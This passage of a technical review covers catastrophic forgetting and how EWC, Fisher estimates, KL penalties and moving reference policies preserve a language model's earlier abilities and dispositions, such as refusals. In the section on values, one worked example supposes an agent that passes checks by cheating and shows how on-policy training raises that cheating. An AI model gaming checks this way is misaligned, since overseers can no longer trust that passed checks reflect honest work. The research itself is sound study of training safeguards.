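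The second experiment used ten Atari games, chosen at random from 19 on which a standard game-playing network could reach human level. The agent trained on one game at a time and returned to each several times. Each game was scored from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. The agent's total stayed below 1 without EWC. Adding EWC let it learn to play several of the games, though it did not match ten separate networks trained on one game each.

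Besides the penalty, this agent had a module for recognising which game it was playing, a separate memory of recent play for each game, and a small number of weights reserved for each game. The penalty for a game applied only after 20 million frames of play. The experiment therefore shows that EWC can work in reinforcement learning as part of a larger system, but it is weaker evidence about the penalty on its own.

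The third experiment tested the Fisher estimate directly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on one game, added random noise to its weights and recorded its score. Noise that was larger on weights with low Fisher values did less harm than noise of the same size spread evenly, so the estimate contains some information about importance. They then added noise only in directions that had no effect according to the estimate. If the estimate were right, this would not have changed the score, but it did as much harm as the noise shaped by the Fisher values. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant. The same error would matter for learned values, since EWC lets new training change the weights freely in those directions.

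In 2025 Loke, Quadri and colleagues repeated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title as the original, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. EWC again reduced forgetting compared with plain training or a uniform penalty, though it sometimes slightly lowered accuracy on later tasks. Their accuracy results did not fully match the original figures. They attribute the gap to differences in tuning, network design or computing power, and also raise the possibility of undisclosed training tricks.

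They also found a problem with the original rule for ending training on each task, which stopped a run when errors on all the tasks so far had risen for more than five checks. Over ten tasks, this rule ended most runs after about two passes through the data because the network was forgetting old tasks, rather than because it had finished learning the new one. With a fixed ten passes per task, EWC had a clear advantage on shuffled digits only for the first task. On digits rotated by up to 90 degrees, which were harder to retain, EWC also did better across all ten tasks. The basic result holds up, but the size of EWC's advantage depends on the tasks and the training schedule.

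### Errors in the Gaussian approximation

Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix can make the penalty too strict or too lax. Suppose the old-task loss is 50(w₁ − w₂)², so only the difference between the weights matters. Raising both to 0.5 would solve the new task from the earlier example without increasing the old-task loss. But each weight has a Fisher value of 100, and the diagonal penalty treats the weights separately, so it heavily penalizes this safe change. EWC would learn only 2% of the new task.

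If the old-task loss is instead 50(w₁ + w₂)², the Fisher values are the same, but moving both weights by 0.1 raises the loss by 2, while the penalty is only 1. If a thousand weights moved together in this way, the penalty would be a thousandth of the actual increase in loss.

The usual reason given for using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix is that the full matrix is far too large for a modern network. Ritter, Botev and Barber developed an intermediate extension of EWC that keeps the interactions between weights in the same layer. It preserves more of what the network learned earlier than the diagonal version does over long sequences of tasks.

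The bowl shape is also accurate only near the anchor. In the one-weight example, a chatbot that refuses a request 99.9% of the time has w = 6.9. Harmful fine-tuning that moves w to 0 lowers the refusal rate to 50%. With λ = 1, the penalty for this change is ½ × 0.001 × 6.9², or 0.024, while the loss on examples of refusal rises by 0.69, about 29 times as much. A larger λ would increase the penalty, but it would do so for every other weight too. Kirkpatrick and colleagues call the reliance on a single point a significant weakness.

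### Penalties for more than two tasks

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed adding a second penalty, anchored at the network's weights after the second task. Huszár objected that this counts the first task twice.

Suppose the best value of a weight is 0 for task A and 1 for task B, and both tasks pull on it with a stiffness of 1. After training on B with a penalty for A, the weight settles at 0.5. The original method then has one penalty anchored at 0 and another at 0.5, and their sum is lowest at 0.25. Training on a third task that does not involve this weight would still move it from 0.5 to 0.25. Because 0.5 was already a compromise with task A, a separate penalty for A favours the older task too much.

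To correct this, Huszár proposes keeping a single penalty, anchored at the most recent weights, with a stiffness equal to the sum of the stiffnesses for all earlier tasks. In the example, this penalty has a stiffness of 2 and is anchored at 0.5. The storage it needs does not grow as tasks accumulate. He concedes that researchers who tune λ separately for each task may partly cancel the bias and never notice it in experiments.

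He also gives a version that keeps separate penalties but moves their anchors. In the example, the anchor for task B moves from 0.5 to 1, the best value for B alone. Developers can then remove one task's penalty and retrain on that task's data while leaving the other penalties in place. In principle, this would let them correct one disposition while the rest stay anchored, although the dispositions may depend on the same weights.

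### Different ways to compute the Fisher information

The original paper did not explain how to compute the Fisher values, and researchers use several methods. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five on a series of image-classification tasks. The exact method computes the squared derivatives for every possible output of each old example and weights them by the network's probabilities. It can also be limited to a random sample of 500 examples. A method that needs less computation draws one output per example from those probabilities. The "empirical" Fisher uses only each example's correct label.

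The last method adds up the derivatives for a batch of examples before squaring, which is a shortcut but also an error. If two examples have derivatives of +1 and −1, the average of the squares is 1, but the square of the sum is 0, so the weight appears not to matter. Van de Ven thinks this is probably the most common method in research on continual learning, because two popular code libraries use it.

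The harder of the two tests split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five tasks of two classes each. The table gives each method's average final accuracy over 30 runs at its best λ.

| Method | Accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.9% | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 |
| One sampled output per example | 83.8% | 817 |
| Empirical (correct label only) | 83.3% | 817 |
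| Empirical, squared by batch | 83.4% | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.5% | 627 |

Van de Ven recommends the exact method, on fewer examples if time is short. It beat the empirical Fisher by 1.6 percentage points, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.7, so the ranking is less certain than the benefit of having a penalty at all. The methods differ more in the λ they need. On the easier handwritten-digit test, all five reached about 99%, but the batch method needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact method did. A λ copied from another paper may therefore give almost no protection.

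### Confident answers count for too little

The empirical Fisher has another flaw when a network is confident. In the one-weight example, if the correct label is always a refusal, the empirical value is (1 − p)² instead of p(1 − p). At a refusal rate of 99%, that is 0.0001 instead of 0.0099, so the disposition that training has instilled most firmly would get the least protection. The two values agree only if the labels in the data vary as often as the network's answers do.

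Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trace much of EWC's poor record on image benchmarks to this flaw. They reverse the sign of the network's raw scores when computing importance, so that a confident correct answer is treated as a confident mistake and has a large derivative. In the example, the reversed refusal probability is 0.01 and the importance rises to 0.98. Bayes' rule doesn't justify the reversal, but it helped in their tests. A model that learned four tasks combining images and text lost 91% of what it had gained on the second task under EWC and 27% with the reversal, and it learned the final task equally well either way. *Improving Weight Regularization Continual Learning Baselines*, a researcher's blog post, likewise argues that common implementations understate what EWC can do because they fail to identify which weights need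 protection.

*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) proposes a more general remedy. The empirical Fisher weights each old example by the squared size of its loss gradient, measured at the network's output. Wiest divides by that size, so well-learned examples count about as much as others. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero but still reduces the contribution of examples that the network fits almost perfectly.

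The same weighting exaggerates the influence of errors in the old data. Wiest trained small networks on two classes of points, with 5% of the points mislabelled. The mislabelled points accounted for 78% of the total importance under the empirical Fisher and 5% after the correction. If a few examples in a chatbot's safety training reward compliance with harmful requests, the uncorrected calculation could put much of the penalty on weights that matter for those examples.

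Neither Wiest's correction nor Liu and Chang's sign reversal helps consistently across different kinds of task. In tests on new data, Wiest's correction raised accuracy on an image benchmark by 2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1) but made no clear difference on TRACE, a series of language tasks. In a separate comparison, Liu and Chang's sign reversal did worse than ordinary EWC on the same image benchmark (56.9% against 59.8%) but much better at dividing images into labelled regions.

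### Other measures of importance

Several other methods keep the quadratic penalty but replace the Fisher value with a different measure. In the table, Ωᵢ is the importance of weight i.

| Method | Ωᵢ | When to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | 1 for every weight | No computation needed |
| EWC | Average of (∂ ln p(y) / ∂θᵢ)² | After the old training |
| Synaptic Intelligence | ωᵢ / (Δᵢ² + ξ) | During the old training |
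| Memory Aware Synapses | Average size of ∂‖z‖ / ∂θᵢ | After the old training |

L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point", is the uniform penalty from the two-weight example. It needs no old data, and it does not measure each weight's importance, so it avoids errors in that measurement.

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, measure how much each weight contributed to the old learning. At every training step, they multiply the change in the weight by the gradient of the loss. The sum of these products, with its sign reversed, is ωᵢ, the amount by which the weight's changes lowered the loss. The weight's importance is ωᵢ / (Δᵢ² + ξ), where Δᵢ is the distance between its starting and final values and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight moved by 2 and lowered the loss by 1, its importance is about 1/4. At a penalty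 strength of 1, moving it all the way back adds a penalty of about ¼ × 2² = 1, which equals the improvement that would be lost.

Synaptic Intelligence measures each weight's importance over the whole course of training, while EWC measures it only at the end. Noise from small training batches tends to inflate the sums ωᵢ, so the best penalty strength is usually below 1. The sum for each weight depends only on that weight's own history and gradient, and *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) points out that a biological synapse could keep such a record if it had a suitable internal state. Developers can apply the method to a finished model only if they recorded these sums during its training.

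Memory Aware Synapses measures how much each weight affects ‖z‖, the magnitude of the vector z of raw scores that the network produces. It needs no labels, so developers could compute it on any collection of prompts. Liu and Chang show that it protects some weights needlessly. A large negative score adds as much to the magnitude as an equally large positive one, but its option already has a probability near zero, so changing the score slightly makes no practical difference.

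Liu and Chang compared most of these methods on networks that first learned 50 image classes and then five more groups of ten, without access to earlier images. The table gives final accuracy over all 100 classes. Online EWC is a variant that gradually discounts older tasks.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 14.6% | 11.4% |
| Online EWC | 29.7% | 23.6% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 19.3% | 9.2% |
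| Memory Aware Synapses | 35.4% | 21.1% |
| EWC with reversed scores | 50.2% | 66.2% |

These figures are far below van de Ven's mainly because the test is harder. Van de Ven's networks were given the pair of classes each image came from, whereas these had to choose among all 100. Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, one of the two libraries that square derivatives by batch, so the result for ordinary EWC may be partly due to a choice of λ that doesn't suit that method.

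All of these methods store one number per weight, averaged over old examples. Wiest notes that an average can hide a weight's importance to a small subset of inputs. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's old training examples are requests for help with weapons, and one weight matters only for refusing them. Its Fisher value over the whole set is then a hundredth of its value on those requests. Developers could compute the values on the weapons requests alone, but the penalty would no longer protect abilities that depend on other weights.

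## Which distance predicts forgetting, and what happens without a penalty

For small changes, a KL penalty and EWC measure nearly the same thing, so we can work out what EWC omits. The two measures differ more over the larger changes that real training makes, and several experiments since 2025 have compared how well each predicts what a model forgets.

### EWC as an approximate KL penalty

Let θ_A be the weights after the old training and δ a small change to them. The log-probability of an output y then changes by about

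gᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_y δ,

where g holds the first derivatives of ln p(y) at θ_A and H_y holds the second derivatives. The KL divergence, with the old policy first, is minus the average of this change over the old policy's outputs. The average of g is zero, because probabilities always add up to one. For the same reason, the average of H_y is minus the Fisher information matrix F. That leaves

KL(old ‖ new) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

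Putting the new policy first changes only the smaller terms that the approximation drops, so the forward and reverse KL agree for small changes.

EWC keeps only the diagonal of F and multiplies the result by λ, so it is a local, diagonal approximation to a KL penalty measured on the old task's data. Both λ and β set the penalty per nat of KL divergence, but λ applies to divergence on old examples and β to divergence on the new prompts. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same derivation for language models.

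The one-weight chatbot from the previous section shows how far we can trust the approximation. Suppose it starts at a refusal rate of 90%, where the Fisher information is 0.09.

| New refusal rate | Quadratic estimate (nats) | KL, old policy first | KL, new policy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89.1% | 0.00045 | 0.00046 | 0.00047 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

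The estimate is close to the true divergence for the smallest change, but it is only half the true value when refusals fall to 10% and much too high when they rise to 99.9%. EWC would penalize strengthening this disposition slightly more than losing most of it.

Kumar and colleagues calculated how far weights can move before a quadratic approximation of this kind becomes unreliable. In their reinforcement learning runs, which lasted 600 steps, the weights passed that limit within about 120 steps. EWC also ignores interactions between weights, which is a second source of error.

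A KL penalty avoids both errors because the program recomputes the probabilities at every step. Its weakness is that developers usually compute it only on the new task's prompts. They could compute the KL on old prompts instead, but they would have to keep the old data and run some of it through the model throughout training.

### What predicted forgetting in RL's Razor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that a divergence measured on new prompts often reveals something about old abilities, though it need not. The paper compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate answers from an outside source, with reinforcement learning, which trains it on its own attempts. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

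Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. To measure forgetting, they tested the language model on six benchmarks of general ability, including common sense, truthfulness and coding, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. Both methods improved the new skill, but reinforcement learning left old scores almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most steeply in mathematics. In chemistry, supervised fine-tuning produced the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion weights.

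They looked for the cause in a system small enough to train hundreds of times. In their ParityMNIST experiment, a three-layer network first learned from 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, then trained further on digits alone. Any label of the right parity counted as correct for a digit, so the network could label a picture of a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Many policies could therefore score perfectly, as in most language tasks. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

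Each method produced about 500 versions of the network, including checkpoints saved during training. The table lists several measures of change and gives the R² for each, which is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL on the new task, original policy first | 0.96 |
| KL on the new task, new policy first | 0.93 |
| Total variation in output probabilities | 0.80 |
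| Change in weights, scaled by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

Networks trained by either method followed the same curve when forgetting was plotted against KL. In the language models, KL with the original policy as the first argument predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attributed the lower R² to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy. On ParityMNIST, KL with the arguments reversed, as in RLHF, predicted forgetting nearly as well.

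The Fisher-weighted measure is essentially the one EWC penalises, computed on the old task's inputs. If the weights had moved only slightly, it should have approximated the divergence on clothing images and tracked forgetting closely. Its R² of 0.58 suggests that the weights had moved too far for the approximation to hold. This is only indirect evidence for penalising outputs rather than weights, because a measure that predicts forgetting poorly in unrestrained runs might still reduce it when added to the loss.

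Because the network was small, Shenfeld and colleagues could also run a more direct test, working out for each image which fully correct policy was closest to the original one. Suppose the network, shown an even digit, gives each even label a probability of 16% and each odd label 4%. The closest correct policy drops the odd labels and rescales the even ones to 20% each. Its KL divergence from the original, with the new policy first, is −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats. Labelling every even digit 0, as one of the supervised runs did, is also fully correct, but the divergence is −ln 0.16, or 1.83 nats.

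They then used supervised fine-tuning to train networks on "oracle" labels drawn from the closest correct policy, and these networks forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off. The low forgetting therefore came from the policy the network learned, and a supervised method could reproduce it.

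### Why training on a model's own outputs forgets less

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that might explain the smaller shift. It is on-policy, so the model trains on outputs it has just produced, and it usually lowers the probability of wrong answers as well as raising that of right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations of these two features on the chemistry task.

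| | Learns from wrong answers | Learns only from right answers |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | GRPO: small shift | 1–0 Reinforce: small shift |
| Fixed outside data | SimPO: large shift | Supervised fine-tuning: large shift |

Only the source of the data mattered. The theoretical argument begins with filtering: sampling from a policy and keeping only the successes gives the closest policy to it that always succeeds. Each step of on-policy training moves the current policy toward its filtered version. Under assumptions that neural networks do not generally meet, training provably converges to the successful policy closest to the original. With a right-or-wrong reward, the optimal policy under a KL penalty approaches this same policy as β shrinks to zero. In the ideal case, removing the penalty therefore has the same result as making it extremely weak. The closest successful policy may still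 be far from the original if the original model rarely succeeds.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also identified on-policy data as the main cause. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. On general knowledge, supervised fine-tuning raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 11.1 percentage points and lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised the score by 14.6 points without lowering the average on other tasks. Lowering β from 0.05 to 0 made little difference to gains or losses, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

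Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can forget less than supervised fine-tuning, although the usual labels for their objectives suggest the opposite. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL to its data, which is called mode-covering, while reinforcement learning with a penalty minimises a reverse KL, which is called mode-seeking. In a simulation where the policy was a single bell curve, minimising the forward KL did cause less forgetting. But when the policy had separate curves for old knowledge and the new task, minimising the reverse KL moved the new-task curve and left the old one largely intact, while minimising the forward KL took probability from the old curve to cover the new target. Reinforcement learning also began to forget when the target was far enough from the starting policy.

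One of Chen and colleagues' language-model results complicates the account in *RL's Razor*. They sampled five answers to each question from the initial model and fine-tuned it on the correct ones. Those answers are samples from the closest successful policy, so by Shenfeld and colleagues' argument, training on them should have caused little forgetting. Yet when Llama 3.2 1B was trained this way on general knowledge, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. The fine-tuned model's KL from the original was 39.3, against 4.1 for GRPO, so it had moved well beyond the policy that generated its data. Repeated training on a few fixed answers may make a model assign them far too much probability. In Qwen models, generating new answers before each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting.

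KL also predicted forgetting less reliably here, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. It distinguished reinforcement learning from supervised training but was a poor predictor of which supervised runs forgot more. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on general knowledge, its KL was higher after learning from another model's answers than from its own answers (48.4 against 39.3), but it forgot less (28.9 points against 34.6).

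*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) offers a rival explanation, that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it skips updates that would teach the model little. GRPO compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt, and if all of them earn the same reward, the rewards don't change the weights. Supervised fine-tuning keeps pushing the model toward the given answer even when the model already knows it or cannot yet learn it.

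The two explanations overlap because selective updating is partly a consequence of on-policy sampling. When every sampled answer is correct, 1–0 Reinforce still changes the weights, but the changes cancel on average. One of Lai and colleagues' results is evidence against selective updating being the main explanation. When they removed the questions that the model could not yet answer, average forgetting over seven image-and-text tasks rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, whereas it should have fallen if those questions caused forgetting. It was still below the 10.4 points lost under supervised fine-tuning.

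Without its KL penalty, GRPO reached nearly the same average accuracy on the seven tasks (59.5% instead of 60.0%), but later training stages became unstable and had to be restarted from earlier checkpoints. The model was also tested on whether it reports objects that are not in a picture. When it reasoned before answering, it scored 74.2% without the penalty, compared with 88.5% with it and 86.6% before training. When it answered directly, it did better without the penalty. A penalty may therefore have little effect on accuracy in the trained tasks but still protect behavior that those tasks don't measure.

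### Reinforcement learning can still forget

Two papers from 2026 challenge the idea that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting by default. According to Kumar and colleagues, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the benchmarks behind the optimistic results mostly cover material from pretraining. It reports forgetting across a sequence of newer and more varied tasks.

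Kumar and colleagues trained image-and-text models on a single new subject and tested ten other abilities separately. One model with 2 billion weights reached 99.8% on questions about medical images but lost 67% of its original score for counting objects. Averages hid such losses because other scores rose. Of 68 runs that learned their subject well, 20 lost more than 20% on their worst benchmark while the average fell by less than 5%. Forgetting was much smaller in four text-only models, where the largest loss was 7.2%.

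Neither kind of anchor was reliable. For the medical-image model, a KL penalty on the training prompts reduced the worst loss to 36%. For another model, Gemma 4 E2B, the worst loss was 53% with the penalty and 13% without it, although neither run was carefully tuned. EWC did well in some settings, but in one case a model's score for reading documents fell from 64.4% to 3.8%. Kumar and colleagues blame the Fisher values, which they computed only at the start and which no longer applied after the weights had moved.

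Their alternative, content-free anchoring, directly measures how the model's outputs change on inputs unrelated to the new task. Before training, the original model predicts the next token at each position in 1,280 sequences of random tokens. During training, a penalty grows as the current model's predictions on those sequences differ more from the original ones. The penalty compares the predicted tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them in the model, so replacing a word with a near-synonym adds little to it. Across three subjects and three model sizes, the largest loss on any benchmark was 9.1%. Anchoring on a curated set of real images and text instead led to losses of up to 20.2%.

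Random text can protect an ability if the weight changes that would damage it also alter the model's predictions on that text. Developers then wouldn't need old data or a list of everything worth keeping. The method is less suited to abilities that the new task directly contradicts.

Kumar and colleagues also ran a version of the parity experiment. GRPO reduced accuracy on clothing from 88.7% to 16.7%, although reinforcement learning had caused relatively little forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' version. Kumar and colleagues' network had never trained on digits and started near chance, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' network had already learned some of the parity task. On-policy training may do little to prevent forgetting when the model has almost no useful behaviour to build on.

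### Recipes that drop the reference policy

The KL penalty is disappearing from training for agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* describes three recipes from 2026 that omit it. The recipe for the language model GLM-5 drops the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". The recipe for Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses neither a penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer's command line, Lambert and his co-authors found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

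Part of the reason is that a program checking whether code runs is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so there is less need to keep the policy near text that the reward model can judge. Long tasks can also make training unstable. The system that generates responses and the system that trains on them can compute slightly different probabilities for the same model, and the model may be updated several times before a long task ends. It then learns from outputs that its current policy might not produce. In TMax, these instabilities were absent below five turns and increased beyond ten.

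The new recipes therefore limit drift from the policy that generated the samples. Older methods such as PPO measure drift by the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, which can be misleading. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.0003 gives a ratio of 3 for a change of only 0.02 percentage points, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 gives a ratio of only 1.1 for a change of 9 percentage points. DPPO, a newer method, uses the difference in probability and excludes tokens from the update when that difference is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also exclude tokens that have drifted too far, but they still measure drift by ratios.

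These limits slow change, as a lower learning rate does, but they don't hold the model near a fixed policy as an anchor would, because they are measured from the sampling policy, which moves along with training. If each update could lower a chatbot's refusal rate by at most one percentage point from the latest sampling policy, 90 updates could take it from 90% to zero.

### What this means for values

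The reasons for dropping the penalty are faster learning and stable training. Most of the evidence that on-policy training causes little forgetting is about skills, but the evidence is also encouraging for dispositions that the new task neither uses nor rewards. For instance, Kumar and colleagues found that a small Qwen model refused 98.3% of harmful prompts both before and after reinforcement learning on school mathematics.

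Dispositions that affect the reward are less secure. On-policy training favours the closest policy among those that succeed, and the reward determines what counts as success. Suppose an agent completes a task honestly 30% of the time, passes the check by cheating 10% of the time and fails otherwise. The closest policy that always passes keeps the same three-to-one ratio of honesty to cheating, so it is honest 75% of the time and cheats 25% of the time. Cheating more than doubles, even though this is the smallest shift that makes the agent always pass. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the optimal policy would cheat only 16% of the time, but it would still fail 36% of the time.

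## Reference policies and weight anchors that move over time

Some developers keep the KL penalty through a long training run but replace the reference policy along the way. The penalty applies to useful learning as well as damage, so if the reference is fixed, the penalty grows as the policy improves. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) observed in *Scaling Up RL* that the KL term could come to dominate the loss until the policy hardly changed.

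Moving the reference to a recent version of the policy removes that drawback but changes what the penalty preserves. Developers may have tested the original policy carefully for refusals and honesty. The new reference includes every change training has made since then, wanted or not, and the penalty now pulls the policy toward this altered version.

### How small steps add up

Suppose each round of training reaches the optimal policy, which multiplies the reference probability of every response by exp(r/β) and rescales. If developers make that policy the new reference and train again on the same reward, the second round multiplies by exp(r/β) once more. After K rounds,

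π_K(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(K r(y)/β) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/(β/K)),

where π₀ is the original policy and ∝ means "equal after rescaling". The right-hand side is the optimal policy for a single round at strength β/K, so K rounds at β end in the same place as one round at β/K.

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses the same algebra to find the policy for a weaker penalty without training it. For each response, the method divides the probability after training by the probability before training, raises this ratio to the power λ, multiplies by the original probability and rescales. This gives the optimal policy at β/λ. With λ = 10, a developer could preview the result of ten rounds after running one.

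The table shows ten rounds at β = 1 for the earlier example, in which a response with probability 0.001 earns 1 more unit of reward than the alternative.

| Round | Probability | Divergence from the previous round's policy (nats) | Divergence from the original policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.129 | 0.044 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.523 | 0.122 | 2.92 |
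| 10 | 0.957 | 0.029 | 6.43 |

The KL divergences between successive policies can sum to much less than the divergence between the last policy and the first. The ten steps sum to 0.48 nats, but the final policy is 6.43 nats from the original. A developer who monitored only the divergence from the current reference would never see it exceed 0.13 nats, and would see it fall in the last three rounds, when the once-rare response already made up most of the answers.

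In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian terms, the policy updates on the same evidence again after each reset. Each further round multiplies the odds of the rare response until the policy almost always gives it, as it would with no penalty.

In practice, rounds usually stop short of the optimum, so they move the policy less than this. If the reward changes between rounds, the total exponent is the sum of the rewards divided by β. Reward errors that differ from round to round then partly cancel, while an error that recurs in every round accumulates.

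If every round of training reached its exact optimum, two responses with equal reward would keep their original relative odds however many times the reference was reset, so a disposition that the reward ignores should survive. But real training also causes accidental changes. A fixed reference keeps penalizing these changes for the rest of the run if they appear on the training prompts, whereas resetting the reference makes them part of the anchor.

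### Resetting the reference in a long run

*Scaling Up RL* describes how NVIDIA researchers trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights for about 16,000 GPU-hours. The training set had some 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. The procedure was roughly this:

1. Train with a KL penalty while tracking the divergence and the scores on held-out problems.
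2. When scores fall or stop improving, or the divergence jumps, copy a recent version of the policy into the reference.
3. Clear the optimizer's memory of past gradients.
4. Resume training, with new data or settings if they seem useful.

The full recipe had eight stages. When the researchers extended the first stage without a reset, programming scores dropped sharply. After a reset, validation scores kept rising under the same settings. The final model improved on its starting point by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

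It is hard to tell how much of this came from the new reference, because every reset also cleared the optimizer state, and later stages added other data, a penalty for answers that never ended, or more samples per prompt. The KL penalty was also tiny (β = 0.0001). If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimal policy's odds of a right answer are exp(10,000) times the reference's, even before any reset. A penalty this weak may stabilize training, but at the optimum it does almost nothing to preserve the original behaviour where the reward opposes it. The benchmarks did not cover refusals or other safety behaviour.

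A jump in divergence also warns developers that the policy is moving away from its anchor, but resetting the anchor to the current policy returns the divergence to zero, which removes the warning. Developers can keep the warning by storing the original policy and periodically measuring divergence from it, even if training no longer uses it as the anchor.

### Elastic Reset

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, took the opposite approach and periodically moved the policy back. Their algorithm has three steps:

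1. After each training step, update a running average of the weights: average ← c × average + (1 − c) × current weights. The constant c is slightly below 1.
2. Every few tens of thousands of steps, replace the policy's weights with the average.
3. Replace the average with the original weights, and continue training.

The value function, a separate predictor of reward, keeps its learning through the resets, which helps the policy recover.

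One test used two translation models, the first translating French into English and the second translating that English into German. Training used only French and German sentences, so the English in the middle could degrade unnoticed. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Final German | Intermediate English |
|---|---|---|
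| French–English model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| No restraint | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Continued practice on French–English | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept nearly all the improvement in German and lost none of the English. It used a very weak KL penalty. In a larger test, a model with 7 billion weights learned to answer technical questions. Ordinary training with a KL penalty lowered its success rate on a programming benchmark from 11.0% to 7.8%, while Elastic Reset left it at 11.0% and achieved slightly higher reward.

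On a film-review task, the full method worked better than resetting the policy straight to the original weights, and better than resetting it to an average that was never itself reset to those weights. The published settings make the second result puzzling. In the translation test, the average's decay rate c was 0.99 and the first reset came after 23,000 steps. If the program updated the average at every step, the original weights would by then make up about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of it, so resetting the average to them should hardly matter. Perhaps the program updated the average less often than the paper describes. Noukhovitch and colleagues chose the reset times by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting, which is harder to do for a disposition that nobody is measuring.

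### References that trail behind the policy

A running average can also serve as the reference. *EMA Policy Gradient* computes the KL penalty against such an average, which lags behind the policy and needs no scheduled resets. The paper credits the idea to two earlier methods, TR-DPO and WARP.

In the one-weight example, with a new-task pull of 1, a penalty of 9 and a learning rate of 0.01, a fixed anchor at 0 held the weight at 0.1 indefinitely. If the anchor is instead a running average of the weight with c = 0.99, the weight reaches 0.16 after 100 steps, 0.63 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 5,000. The weight stops moving only when the average equals it, which makes the penalty zero. So a trailing anchor works much like a learning rate about ten times lower.

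A trailing anchor can also make training unstable if the penalty is too strong. For a single weight, the gap between the policy and the average stays bounded only if the learning rate times β times the Fisher information is below 1 + c. When c = 1, the anchor is fixed and the limit is 2, as in EWC.

A 1.5-billion-weight model trained with an averaged reference and a better estimator of the KL reached 53.9% on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, against 50.8% with GRPO. With the same two changes, a 3-billion-weight model that answers questions with a search engine rose from 29.7% to 45.8% on one benchmark. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the averaged reference, and they measure new skills rather than retention.

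### Combining the original policy with the current one

Standard RLHF uses a KL penalty to keep the policy near the original one and PPO's clipping to keep each update near the current one. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that these restraints conflict more as the current policy moves away from the original. Fewer policies are then close to both, and training cannot reach better ones outside this overlap.

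Their method replaces the two separate restraints with a single objective:

E[A(x, y)] − β [α KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) KL(π ‖ π_t)].

A is the advantage, meaning the reward minus its average for that prompt, and π_t is the current policy. The number α, between 0 and 1, divides the penalty between the two references. Each KL term contains the logarithm of its reference, so the weighted sum equals one KL penalty toward a blended reference, plus a constant:

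π_blend(y) ∝ π₀(y)^α π_t(y)^(1−α).

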